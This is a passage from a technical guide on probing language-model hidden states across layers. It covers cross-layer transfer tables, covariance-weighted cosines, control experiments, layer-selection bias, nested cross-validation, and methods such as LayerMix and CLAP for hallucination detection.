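| Layer 24 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.94 | **0.94** |

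The bold diagonal is the ordinary curve of refitted probes. It rises gently from 0.85 to about 0.95 and does not reveal that anything else has changed.

Layers 16 to 24 form a **stable block**, in which a probe trained at any one layer works at the others, so one direction is enough for all three. Layers 4 to 16 form a **drifting diagonal**, in which each probe works moderately well at the next layer in the table but is near chance two steps away. A new probe still succeeds at every layer, so someone who saw only the first row might wrongly conclude that the model loses the information by layer 12.

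The top right and bottom left corners form a **negative region**, where scores are below 0.5. The layer-4 probe scores 0.20 at layer 24, and reversing its sign would give 0.80, so it still separates the classes but with the sign flipped. Averaging a score of 0.20 with one of 0.80 gives 0.50, which hides both the separation and the flip. Replacing every score below 0.5 with its mirror image also hides the flip, and it pushes pure noise above 0.5.

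Real tables can be lopsided. If a layer adds a new component and leaves the old one in place, as when (4, 0) becomes (4, 3), a probe trained at the earlier layer still works at the later one. But a probe trained at the later layer that relies mainly on the new component fails at the earlier layer, because that component doesn't exist there yet.

Three precautions make such a table trustworthy:

- Use the same held-out examples at every layer. Hidden states change little from one layer to the next, so testing a layer-8 probe at layer 12 on its own training examples would inflate the score. All tokens from one text belong on the same side of the split, because they are not independent.
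- Decide whether the probe keeps its old standardisation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* kept it when moving probes between models. Using the new layer's averages shifts every score equally and leaves the AUROC alone, but using its standard deviations changes the probe's direction.
- Use linear probes to compare directions. A small neural network has no single direction, and *Grounding Probes* warns that it can compute the label itself instead of finding it in the hidden state.

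Gilg and colleagues made a table of this kind for the preference probes in Gemma-3-27B, using correlations instead of AUROCs. Probes from layer 26 onward worked well on one another's layers, and neighbouring probes in this late block had cosines of at least 0.8. Early probes, from layers 2 to 17, were almost perpendicular to the late ones and transferred poorly to them. The refitted curve reaches a correlation of about 0.6 by layer 2 and climbs smoothly to its peak near the middle, so it doesn't show this break. The stable block covers only a little more than half of the model's 62 layers, although Gilg and colleagues describe the direction as stable across most of the network.

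### Step 5: Compare directions using the data's variance

Plain cosine similarity between the probes' weights is a misleading substitute for the transfer table when the hidden states vary far more in some dimensions than in others, because it treats all dimensions as equally important.

Two probes can rank most examples in a similar order even when the cosine between their weights is strongly negative. Suppose the weights are a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), which have a cosine of −0.8. If the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the first dimension, which both probes weight equally, dominates both scores.

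Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies in the test data and how the dimensions vary together:

weighted cosine = (a·Σb) / (√(a·Σa) × √(b·Σb))

If the two dimensions are uncorrelated, this gives (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83. The formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so you can score the examples with both probes and correlate the results without building the matrix.

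Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of truthfulness data at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested each on the others. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in the AUROCs, while the plain cosine explained 56%. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of truth directions, yet the probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The hidden states have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, so differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions hardly affect the scores. In simulations with five kinds of synthetic data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variance, while the plain cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

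*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a weaker link. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven datasets in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reading the last layer at the token that ends the answer. The plain cosine between two probes correlated at r = 0.59 with how well one transferred to the other's dataset. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.35, which can be set against the R² of 0.98. The two studies also used different models, layers and data, so the fairest comparison is between 0.56 and 0.98 in Ying and colleagues' own experiment. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a cosine of 0.4 is far above chance, although Azizian and colleagues call probes with cosines below 0.5 nearly orthogonal.

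Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind the tight fit to future work, but one case is easy to derive. Let d be the difference between the class means in the test data, and let b be the probe that linear discriminant analysis would fit there. Then b = Σ⁻¹d, so a·Σb reduces to a·d, the gap between the two classes' average scores under probe a. The weighted cosine is then a's gap divided by b's gap, with each gap measured in standard deviations of that probe's own scores. If b separates the class averages by 1.8 standard deviations and the weighted cosine is 0.5, then a separates them by 0.9. Ying and colleagues mainly used logistic regression, so this holds only approximately for their probes.

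The weighted cosine is better for explaining transfer than for forecasting it. Computing it requires a probe trained on the test data, and anyone with the labels to train that probe could measure the transfer directly.

Ying and colleagues compared datasets at a single layer, and their result may not hold for comparisons between layers. The natural extension is to use the covariance at the layer where the probe is tested. Each pair of layers then has two values, one for each direction of transfer, corresponding to the pair's two cells in the transfer table. Plain cosines can still describe how a direction changes between layers, as long as the researcher keeps their signs and estimates their noise by splitting the data in half.

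*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that aligning two models' hidden states more closely did not mean that probes transferred better between them. Probes based on the difference between class means transferred best, matching or beating logistic regression. They are also a sensible first choice for transfer between layers, although the study did not test that.

### Step 6: Run the controls at every layer

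**Shuffled labels** show what score the procedure gives when there is no signal to find. With more dimensions than examples, a probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly on its training data, but its AUROC on new examples should be close to 0.5. A higher average means information is leaking between the training and test sets. Bhandari and colleagues compared each AUROC with 1,000 shuffled versions and accepted a result only if none scored as high. This one-sided test would label a near-perfect reversal "not significant", so a sweep that looks for reversals needs a two-sided test. If the researcher reports only the best layer, they also have to pick the best layer again for each shuffle.

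A researcher can get a baseline for a particular direction by drawing 1,000 **random directions** and calculating each one's AUROC at every layer. If the classes differ along the few dimensions with the most variance, many random directions will separate them to some extent, and a score of 0.65 may be unremarkable. Rotating the whole space is a much weaker control. In the forum thread, probes still worked after a rotation, and the poster took this as evidence that the information lies in the geometry of the hidden states. As the reply points out, a retrained probe should work just as well, because rotation preserves distances and angles.

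**Text length** can be a proxy for the label if, for example, wrong answers tend to be longer. The simplest check is to predict the label from length alone and plot that AUROC as a horizontal line. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length is better still.

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove such cues by changing the labels. They followed each answer with "True" in one copy and "False" in another, and trained the probe to detect whether the word was appropriate. Length alone can't predict this label, because every answer appears with both words. In Gemma-2-2b-it, these probes, trained only on trivia questions, had an AUROC of 0.759 on new trivia questions and 0.745 on a second dataset. Probes trained on plain right-or-wrong labels fell from 0.769 to 0.654. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the difference.

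However, their labels do not fully prevent a probe from using answer length. If 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong, a probe could be correct 70% of the time by learning to accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. Their most successful probes were small neural networks, which can learn such combinations of length and label.

The same labels may explain why neural networks beat linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 in this study. To judge the added word, a probe must combine it with the answer's correctness, which a linear probe can't do unless the model has already done so. With ordinary labels, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* found that neural networks and linear probes differed by at most 0.01 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

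**Negated and paraphrased items** test what the probe has learned. The city probes that Poulis and colleagues trained had excellent scores at layers 4 to 10, but not on statements containing "not", so this control has to cover every layer, not only the best one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated versions of the same facts. It counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, so reporting the score itself is more informative. Paraphrases test whether the probe depends on particular wording. All versions of a fact should stay on the same side of the train/test split, unless the researcher wants to hold the facts constant and change only the wording.

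**An untrained model** has the same architecture but random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the input words, so a probe can do well if those words predict the label. If the untrained model reaches 0.80 at some layer and the trained one reaches 0.85, most of the trained model's score doesn't depend on training. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) includes this control and another that shuffles the order of the layers. If a measure of how hidden states change across layers gives the same result after shuffling, it doesn't depend on depth.

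### Checklist

| Record or do | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Name the vector, the numbering, and whether the last entry is normalised | Comparing different quantities, or editing the wrong layer |
| Name the token and how any averaging works | Treating one token's curve as the whole model's |
| Standardise at each layer, using training data only | A curve that reflects vector length or a changing penalty |
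| Test every layer's probe at every layer, on the same held-out items | Mistaking a turned or reversed direction for lost information |
| Keep the signs of cosines and correlate the probes' scores | Judging agreement by dimensions that barely vary |
| Plot shuffled labels, random directions, length and an untrained model beside the main curve | Crediting the model with a signal from chance or surface cues |
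| Repeat the test with negated and paraphrased items at every layer | Naming the wrong property |

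## Choosing a layer without overstating the result

A sweep of a 32-layer model gives 33 scores, counting the embedding, and papers often report only the highest. That score tends to be too high, because the top-scoring layer is often one that did unusually well on those particular test items.

### The luck in a maximum

Suppose no layer carries any information about the label. With 40 positive and 40 negative test items, a useless probe has an average AUROC of 0.5 and a standard error of

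√((40 + 40 + 1) / (12 × 40 × 40)) ≈ 0.065

One such probe scores 0.63 or more, two standard errors above chance, about 2% of the time. With 33 independent probes, at least one reaches that score about half the time, and the best score averages about 0.635. A paper that reported only the best probe's layer would appear to have found a weak signal.

Neighbouring layers have such similar hidden states that their probes make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller than it would be if the layers were independent. If 33 layers varied as if they were only five independent ones, the best useless probe would average about 0.58. A larger test set also reduces the inflation. With 2,000 items of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.009, and the best of 33 independent useless probes would average only 0.52.

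When there is a real signal, luck matters only among the layers with the highest scores, because a layer with a true AUROC of 0.60 will almost never beat one at 0.90. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers in each model and found that the peak layer's accuracy exceeded that of a layer chosen on separate data by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Its preliminary runs had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. That alone can make larger models look better, so comparisons between models should use the same number of layers in each.

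An inflation of 0.02 hardly affects a claim that a signal exists when the AUROC is 0.9, but it could account for all of a new detector's 0.01 improvement over an old one.

### Nested cross-validation

The inflation disappears if the researcher chooses the layer without using the test items. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this for a probe that predicts whether Qwen3-4B will solve a programming task. The probe reads the last prompt token, before the model has written any code. Di Cicco had 444 tasks and repeated these steps 50 times:

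1. Set aside a random fifth of the tasks as the test set.
2. Divide the remaining tasks into five parts, called folds. At each layer, train a probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, until every fold has had its turn, then average the five scores.
3. Take the layer and the regularisation strength with the best average, and retrain that probe on all the training tasks.
4. Score it once on the test set.

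This is nested cross-validation, because the layer is chosen within each training set. The average test AUROC of 0.881 describes the whole procedure rather than any one layer, since the winning layer changed from split to split. Layer 30 won 16 times, layer 29 won 13, layer 33 won 8, and each of the other five layers won at least twice.

Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, but all 50 random splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so the interval mostly reflects how much the average depends on the splits. A standard formula for the uncertainty from having only 444 tasks gives about ±0.035.

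The search also covered only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, and the layers selected most often were at the early end of that range. Nested cross-validation gives a fair score for the layers it searches, but a layer before 29 might have done better.

A check for selection bias has to compare the nested cross-validation score with the highest ordinary cross-validation score among the settings tried. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that ordinary cross-validation differed from nested by +0.005 in one model and −0.026 in another, and concludes that choosing settings did not inflate its results. But the ordinary version used a fixed setting of eight dimensions instead of the best-scoring one, so this comparison gives little evidence about the effect of picking the best layer.

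Nested cross-validation also assumes that future cases resemble the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) chose layers for ten lie-detection probes in Llama 3.3 70B. Standard validation picked layers 4 and 5 for two of them, but these layers were weak or near chance on most of the evaluations. An early layer can score best when the validation data contain an easy cue, much as the layer-4 city probe was almost perfect until it was tested on sentences containing "not". The study used later layers for its main results, but these weren't reliable either. One of the two probes, moved to layer 36, had an AUROC of 0.956 on one evaluation and 0.000 on another.

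### Items that share a question

Random folds are suitable only when the items are independent. Studies of generated answers often sample several answers to each question, so their items are not independent. If some answers to a question are in the training folds and others are in the test fold, a probe can score well by using features that identify the question.

Suppose a model gets question A wrong nine times in ten and question B wrong once in ten. A probe that has only learned to distinguish the two questions gives every answer to A the same high score and every answer to B the same low one. A randomly chosen wrong answer then outranks a randomly chosen right one 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe scores right and wrong answers to A the same.

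Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers to each question and kept all ten on the same side of the split. They note that the released code of HARP, another hallucination detector, splits by answer instead. They also report a within-question AUROC, which compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. The probe in the example would score 0.5 on this measure. The within-question score is still needed when the data is split by question, because a probe can learn what difficult questions have in common and apply that to new ones.

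The shared element can also be a person or a topic. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, used a dataset with several questions about each scientist. When they kept all questions about a scientist in the same fold, a hidden-state probe in a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.765 (0.730 in the paper's text). When questions about the same scientist could appear in both the training and test data, it rose to 0.904. The probe improved by similar amounts in a Mistral and a Qwen model. The first figure comes from five-fold cross-validation and the second from repeated single splits, so the shared scientists may not account for the whole difference. But a detector based on deleting words from the question rose only from 0.908 to 0.917 in the same Llama comparison, which suggests that the change in procedure had little effect.

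Exact copies are the extreme case of leakage between folds. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a control that should have contained no signal gave AUROCs close to 1.0 because ordinary folds had put some bit-identical hidden states in both the training and test sets. Keeping the copies in the same fold removed the problem.

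Grouping doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes for errors inserted into worked solutions, and scores with and without grouping agreed to within 0.003 in all five models. A likely reason is that each problem came in both clean and corrupted versions, so recognising the problem helped little in predicting the label. Grouping is still safer, since the researcher can't know in advance whether it will matter.

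When cross-validation is used to choose a layer, the inner folds need to be grouped by question as well as the outer ones. Otherwise the search may pick the layer where the question is easiest to identify rather than the one where the error is. *The Confidence Manifold* grouped only the outer folds, which keeps the final score fair but can lead to a poor choice of settings. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) kept matched pairs together while choosing among 32 layers, and took the earliest layer with the highest score.

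### LayerMix

Choosing one layer throws away whatever the others could add. LayerMix, a method from Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, keeps several layers and chooses them using only the training data:

1. At every layer, score a logistic regression probe by five-fold cross-validation within the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest average AUROC.
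3. Retrain one probe at each of these layers on all the training data.
4. For a new item, average the five probabilities.

Lee and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, reading the last token. They used three datasets, each with 4,135 to 20,000 supplied answers. For 5,000 examples, scoring the layers takes about 30 seconds on one GPU, and training the final probes takes about five more seconds. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

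| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LayerMix (best five) | 0.954 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| All layers, averaged equally | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Layer at three quarters of the depth | 0.934 |
| All layers, cross-layer attention probing | 0.928 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Random layer | 0.918 |
| Layer at one quarter of the depth | 0.910 |

Lee and colleagues call the best single layer an "oracle" because picking it requires knowing the results. LayerMix matches it without that knowledge. The gain of 0.002 is tiny, and a stricter nested check moved the estimates by up to 0.010. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of LayerMix is that it avoids choosing a layer in hindsight, rather than improving accuracy.

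Averaging neighbouring layers should give only a small gain. If the random errors of five probes have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by only 8%. Changing the number of layers also made little difference, with three, seven or ten giving 0.952 or 0.953.

The comparison lacks a useful baseline, a single layer chosen by cross-validation and scored separately from the oracle. Lee and colleagues report both in one row, with the same numbers. With thousands of examples, the two scores would probably be close. If so, most of LayerMix's advantage over the middle layer comes from using the layers' scores at all, and little from averaging.

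How much selection helps also depends on the dataset. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LayerMix scored 0.942 and the average of all layers scored 0.916. On FaithDial, a set of dialogues, the average of all layers scored slightly higher than LayerMix, 0.958 to 0.957.

Lee and colleagues say they balanced labels across folds but do not mention grouping answers by question. Their TruthfulQA data contain about five answers per question, and correct answers to the same question often paraphrase one another. Some of the 0.942 score may therefore come from matching test answers to near-copies in the training data. This would affect every trained method in the table, though not necessarily by the same amount.

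### Cross-layer attention probing

LayerMix gives each chosen layer the same weight for every item. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* describes a method, CLAP, that instead learns how to weight the layers and can weight them differently for each response. CLAP takes the hidden states of one token at all layers and treats them as a sequence, like words in a sentence. A learned projection shrinks each hidden state to 128 numbers, and a learned summary vector goes at the start of the sequence. A transformer of one or two layers can then use attention to draw information from any of the language model's layers into the summary vector. A linear classifier uses that vector to estimate the probability of a hallucination.

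CLAP's design makes sense if the informative layers differ between responses and there are enough labelled examples to learn which ones to use. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, LayerMix outperformed CLAP in all nine combinations, but the test was somewhat unfavourable to CLAP. It used three folds instead of five, so each CLAP model trained on two thirds of the data rather than four fifths. It also used supplied answers, whereas CLAP was designed for generated ones.

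CLAP's results are mixed too. On trivia questions in Llama 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.820, slightly below the 0.826 to 0.828 of a simpler probe that shrinks each layer's state, joins the results end to end and applies a linear classifier.

CLAP's stronger results come from tests on a different dataset from the one used for training. Its developers compared it with several ways of choosing among single-layer probes, across twenty such pairs of datasets. CLAP was 1.3 to 3.6% better than the layer that had scored best on the training dataset in four models, and 1.6% worse in the fifth. It was better than using whichever layer was most confident about each response in three models, and worse in two. CLAP can also score poorly on a new dataset. A probe trained on trivia in Llama 7B had an AUROC of only 0.574 on questions about which country a city is in.

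### A peak in intrinsic dimension

Wang and colleagues proposed a rule that uses the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states to choose a layer without labels. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two numbers are enough to locate any point on the sheet.

They estimate it from each hidden state's two nearest neighbours. For every hidden state at a layer, divide the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest one, and call the ratio μ. If the points are spread evenly at the scale of these distances in d dimensions, the share of points whose ratio exceeds x is

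P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

Half the points have a ratio above 2 in one dimension, but above only 1.07 in ten, because there is far more room just beyond the nearest neighbour. The formula plots as a straight line with slope −d on logarithmic axes, so fitting a line to the observed ratios gives the dimension.

Wang and colleagues found that the dimension often peaks in the middle layers and again, usually higher, near the output. They suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning, and that the late peak reflects the return of details about wording as the model prepares the next token. Their rule therefore selects the first effective peak, starting from the earliest layer. It skips a peak if the dimension then climbs without a break through the rest of a fixed window and ends above the peak. If every peak is skipped, the rule selects the earliest one.

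For example, suppose the dimensions at nine layers are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 15, 14, 12 and 16, and the window is three layers. The first peak is 10. The next three values, 9, 11 and 13, rise steadily and end above it, so the rule skips this peak. The next peak is 15. The three values after it, 14, 12 and 16, don't rise steadily, so the rule selects the layer with 15, although the last layer has a higher dimension.

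Wang and colleagues compared this rule with six other criteria. They used each criterion to choose a layer, then trained a small neural network on labelled answers, using the last generated token's representation at that layer. The table shows average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Layer chosen | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
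|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak of dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Least curvature (change of direction from token to token) | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Largest gradient relative to the probe's weights | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Highest effective rank | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
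| Most consistent gradient | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

The rule clearly beats choosing the layer with the highest dimension, which is often very late. It has a much smaller advantage over choosing by validation loss, which means training a probe at each layer and keeping the one with the lowest error on separate labelled data. On questions the two methods are nearly tied, and they score within 0.003 of each other when the probe reads the end of the first sentence. In Llama-3.2-1B, validation loss did slightly better when the probe read the last generated token (0.711 against 0.706). The new rule's advantage is larger on summaries, especially in Mistral.

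The rule also saves little time. For all 32 layers, computing the dimension took about 10 seconds and computing the validation losses took about 30. The probe at the chosen layer still needs labels, so most projects already have the labels for a proper search. The rule is more useful when labels are scarce, because it can use thousands of unlabelled hidden states and chance patterns in a small labelled set can't affect its choice. Someone could still tune the window length to the test results. Wang and colleagues used a window of seven layers for most models and three for the smallest, and report that other lengths changed the results little, except on trivia questions read at the end of the first sentence.

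### Fixed depths

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to fix the layer before seeing any scores. Using the middle layer requires no labels or search, and in the comparison by Lee and colleagues its score came within 0.013 of LayerMix's. This choice relies on the signal appearing at about the same relative depth in every model and task. That assumption held reasonably well for their three models of similar size and three sets of supplied answers, but it would fail for the arithmetic statements that Poulis and colleagues tested.

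Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, place their probe at 95% of the model's depth by default, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model. They justify this by saying that medium-to-high layers contain rich information about meaning and about whether named entities are consistent. The rule also assumes that this information is still easy to read just before the output, where the model is preparing the next token.

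Their own search doesn't support a single fixed depth. It used Bayesian optimisation, which tried three random layers and then used the results to make five further choices, so it may have missed better layers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it chose layer 22, at a depth of 0.69. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it chose "layer 29", although that model has only 28 layers, so the count probably includes the embedding. The search also balanced detection against damage to the model's ordinary predictions, so the layer it chose may not be the best for detection alone.

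These results don't directly contradict the good performance of the middle layer. Liang and Wang score each token of names, dates and citations in long generated texts, while Lee and colleagues score the last token of a supplied answer. A default depth from one set-up is therefore only weak evidence for which depth to use in the other.

Some methods use a fixed range of layers instead of a single one. Sharma and colleagues use blocks 15 to 23 in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because Qwen has 28 layers and Llama has 32, the same range is relatively deeper in Qwen. A range leaves more room for error than a single layer, but it still relies on earlier studies having located the signal correctly.

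### When the curve is flat

In Di Cicco's data, each layer's average cross-validated AUROC was between 0.873 and 0.878. With differences this small, the choice of "best" layer depends heavily on which tasks are in the training set. If one layer is truly 0.003 better than another and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.01, the worse layer will score higher 38% of the time.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a similar plateau. In a 4-billion-parameter model, AUROC peaked at 0.726 at layer 23, but the interval for that layer (0.708 to 0.745) overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. AUROC also peaked at layer 23 in an 8-billion-parameter model, but because the plateau is wide, that agreement is weak evidence that layer 23 is special.

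The selected layers can change between runs even on the same data. *BLADE* (2026) selects four layers for a probe that judges whether a model has reasoned long enough to answer. Ten runs on one fixed split gave very different sets of layers but nearly the same AUROC. The average overlap between two sets (shared layers divided by distinct layers across the two sets) was 0.12 in Qwen3-8B and 0.13 in Qwen3-4B. For comparison, two sets of four that share one layer have an overlap of 0.14, and picking four of 36 layers at random would give about 0.07 on average. *BLADE* suggests that many combinations work equally well because the residual stream preserves the same information across many layers.

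Reporting only "layer 23" may lead readers to look for a mechanism there. A more accurate report gives the whole curve and the range of layers that can't be distinguished from the best one on the available data. Checking which layers' intervals overlap is a crude way to find that range, because every layer is tested on the same questions and their scores rise and fall together. A better method is to resample the test questions many times, recalculate every layer's AUROC on each resample, and look at the differences between layers. Layers that are consistently worse than the best one fall outside the range. It is also informative to report how many times each layer came out best in nested cross-validation, as Di Cicco does.

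Some layer curves vary more than sampling error around a plateau would explain. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B at the layer their rule selected and at three layers on either side. On trivia questions, all seven AUROCs were between 0.847 and 0.856. On PsiLoQA, another question-answering dataset, the AUROC was 0.885 at the selected layer, 0.792 at the next and 0.856 at the one after. With 8,103 test items, sampling error is far too small to explain the drop. Neighbouring hidden states are usually very similar, so an unstable fit at that layer is the more likely cause. Retraining the probe with different random seeds or training samples could check this.

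The direction can still change from layer to layer even where the curve is flat. LayerMix avoids this problem by averaging the probabilities from separate probes. Averaging the probes' weights into one direction would be safe only within a range of layers where the transfer table shows that each layer's probe works on the other layers.

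## At what depth hallucination becomes readable

In most layer sweeps of open models, the hallucination signal peaks between about a third and four fifths of the way through the network. Where it peaks within that range depends on the model family, the token and the kind of error. It also depends on whether the model was given an answer, generated one or had only processed the question, because a probe can detect different things in each case.

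### Supplied answers

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan swept the layers of instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each, and Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. The models were quantised (their weights were rounded to 4 bits) to fit on a small graphics card. The study used four datasets of 400 items each: misconceptions from TruthfulQA, questions with a supporting passage from HaluEval-QA, claims about Wikipedia topics from FEVER, and a synthetic set of simple facts such as capital cities. About half the items in each dataset were false, and the probes read the hidden state at the last token of the answer.

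On the first three datasets, linear probes peaked at blocks 13 to 17 in Llama, 14 to 18 in Mistral and 19 to 20 in Qwen, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.998. The paper gives Qwen's range as 19 to 25, but the 25 comes from a small neural network that scored 0.998 on HaluEval-QA. The linear probe scored 0.997 on the same dataset at block 19. In Llama, the HaluEval-QA curve stays at about 0.998 from block 12 to block 24, so the exact position of its peak means little.

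Aiersilan averaged each block's AUROC over three training runs and picked the block with the highest average, apparently on the same items used for testing. The test set was a fifth of 400 items, or 80. With 40 items in each class, an AUROC of 0.914 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a peak measured at block 13 could really be at block 15. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed block per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02.

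The split balanced true and false items, but the paper does not describe grouping them by question, so a question's true answer could be in the training set and its false answer in the test set. This probably did not inflate the TruthfulQA scores, because a probe that merely recognised the question would tend to give the test answer the same label as the training answer, which would be wrong.

The synthetic set has a more serious problem. It draws on 78 facts, with one true and one false item for each, so it has 156 different items rather than 400. Unless the wording varies in a way the paper does not describe, many items must be copies, and a random split would put copies in both the training and test sets. The near-perfect scores on this set, with linear peaks anywhere from block 17 to block 32, are therefore poor evidence about depth.

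The same study tested detectors that sample several new answers to the prompt and measure how much those answers disagree. None had an AUROC above 0.541. This was inevitable where the true and false answers share a prompt, because these detectors don't use the supplied answer and so have no basis for scoring the two differently.

Two other measures in the study peaked at the start of the network. One was attention entropy, which is high when the last answer token spreads its attention widely. On HaluEval-QA, its AUROC at the first block was between 0.866 and 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But attention in the first block can compare little more than individual words and their positions, so the signal could also come from shared words or answer length. On the other three datasets, the best AUROC at any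 of the three blocks measured was 0.774.

The second measure was the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. In 6 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, this ratio was highest at the embedding. The embedding of the last token contains no information about the rest of the answer, so a high ratio there can only reflect which words the answers end with. Bürger and colleagues chose their layers using a similar ratio. Aiersilan's results show that such a ratio can select a layer where a probe would do badly.

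Lee and colleagues, who developed LayerMix, tested the base versions of the same three models. On TruthfulQA, the best layers were 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen, each within one layer of Aiersilan's 13, 16 and 19. This agreement is reassuring because the two studies used different samples and different versions of the models. On two sets of dialogues, the best layers were 12 and 13 in Llama, 14 on both in Mistral and 18 on both in Qwen.

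### The mean shift at the best layer

Lee and colleagues also examined how much of the signal lies along the class-mean difference, which they call the mean shift. The table gives AUROCs averaged over their nine model-dataset combinations.

| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean-shift direction alone | 0.834 |
| The mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All dimensions, without regularisation | 0.928 |
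| All dimensions, with strong L2 regularisation | 0.952 |
| Everything except the mean-shift direction | 0.499 |

The paper cites the fall to 0.499 as evidence that a single mean shift dominates the signal, but the same fall would happen with any label that a linear probe can read. Removing the class-mean difference leaves the two classes with the same average in every remaining direction. Logistic regression then fits best with every weight at zero, which gives all items the same score.

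The other dimensions can still be useful despite this result, as a small example shows. Suppose false answers have the hidden state (1 + n, n) and true ones have (n, n), where n is noise that varies from text to text. The class-mean difference is (1, 0). Reading the first number alone gives an imperfect score because it includes the noise. The weights (1, −1) separate the classes perfectly, but only by using the second number, which carries no signal of its own, to subtract the noise. Removing the first number leaves only n, and the score falls to chance.

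The 0.834 is more informative because it shows that one direction does fairly well and that the other dimensions add a good deal. Lee and colleagues tried linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for how dimensions vary together, with a correction that stabilises the estimates. It reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. Small neural networks never differed from the regularised linear probe by more than 0.002. In these data, then, the classes differ mainly in their averages, but a probe has to use many dimensions to read that difference well.

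The direction of the shift also changes with the dataset. Directions from different datasets had an average absolute cosine of only 0.12. When Lee and colleagues divided TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the two directions had a cosine of 0.85. Probes also transferred poorly between datasets. In Mistral-7B, they averaged 0.703 even after adapting to 500 examples from the new dataset, compared with 0.931 within a dataset.

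The results from Aiersilan and from Lee and colleagues apply only to answers supplied to the model, mostly in matched true and false pairs. Lee and colleagues ran a small test of this limit on 817 TruthfulQA examples in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers. The mean-shift direction from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model generated, which is no better than guessing. The directions for supplied and generated answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095. The best layers for supplied answers may therefore not be the best for detecting a model's own mistakes.

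### Claims that the source does not support

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues tried to detect sentences that a source document does not support. An "observer" model reads the document and then a sentence written by another model, and they apply a linear probe to the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. For the news datasets, a GPT-4.1 model wrote both the faithful sentences and the hallucinated ones, which had to contain a made-up detail.

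On summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the probe in Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 score of 0.98 by layer 17 of 42 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37, a range that covers half the network. (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that really are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated sentences that the probe flags.) In GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers, the highest score was only 0.78, at layer 11.

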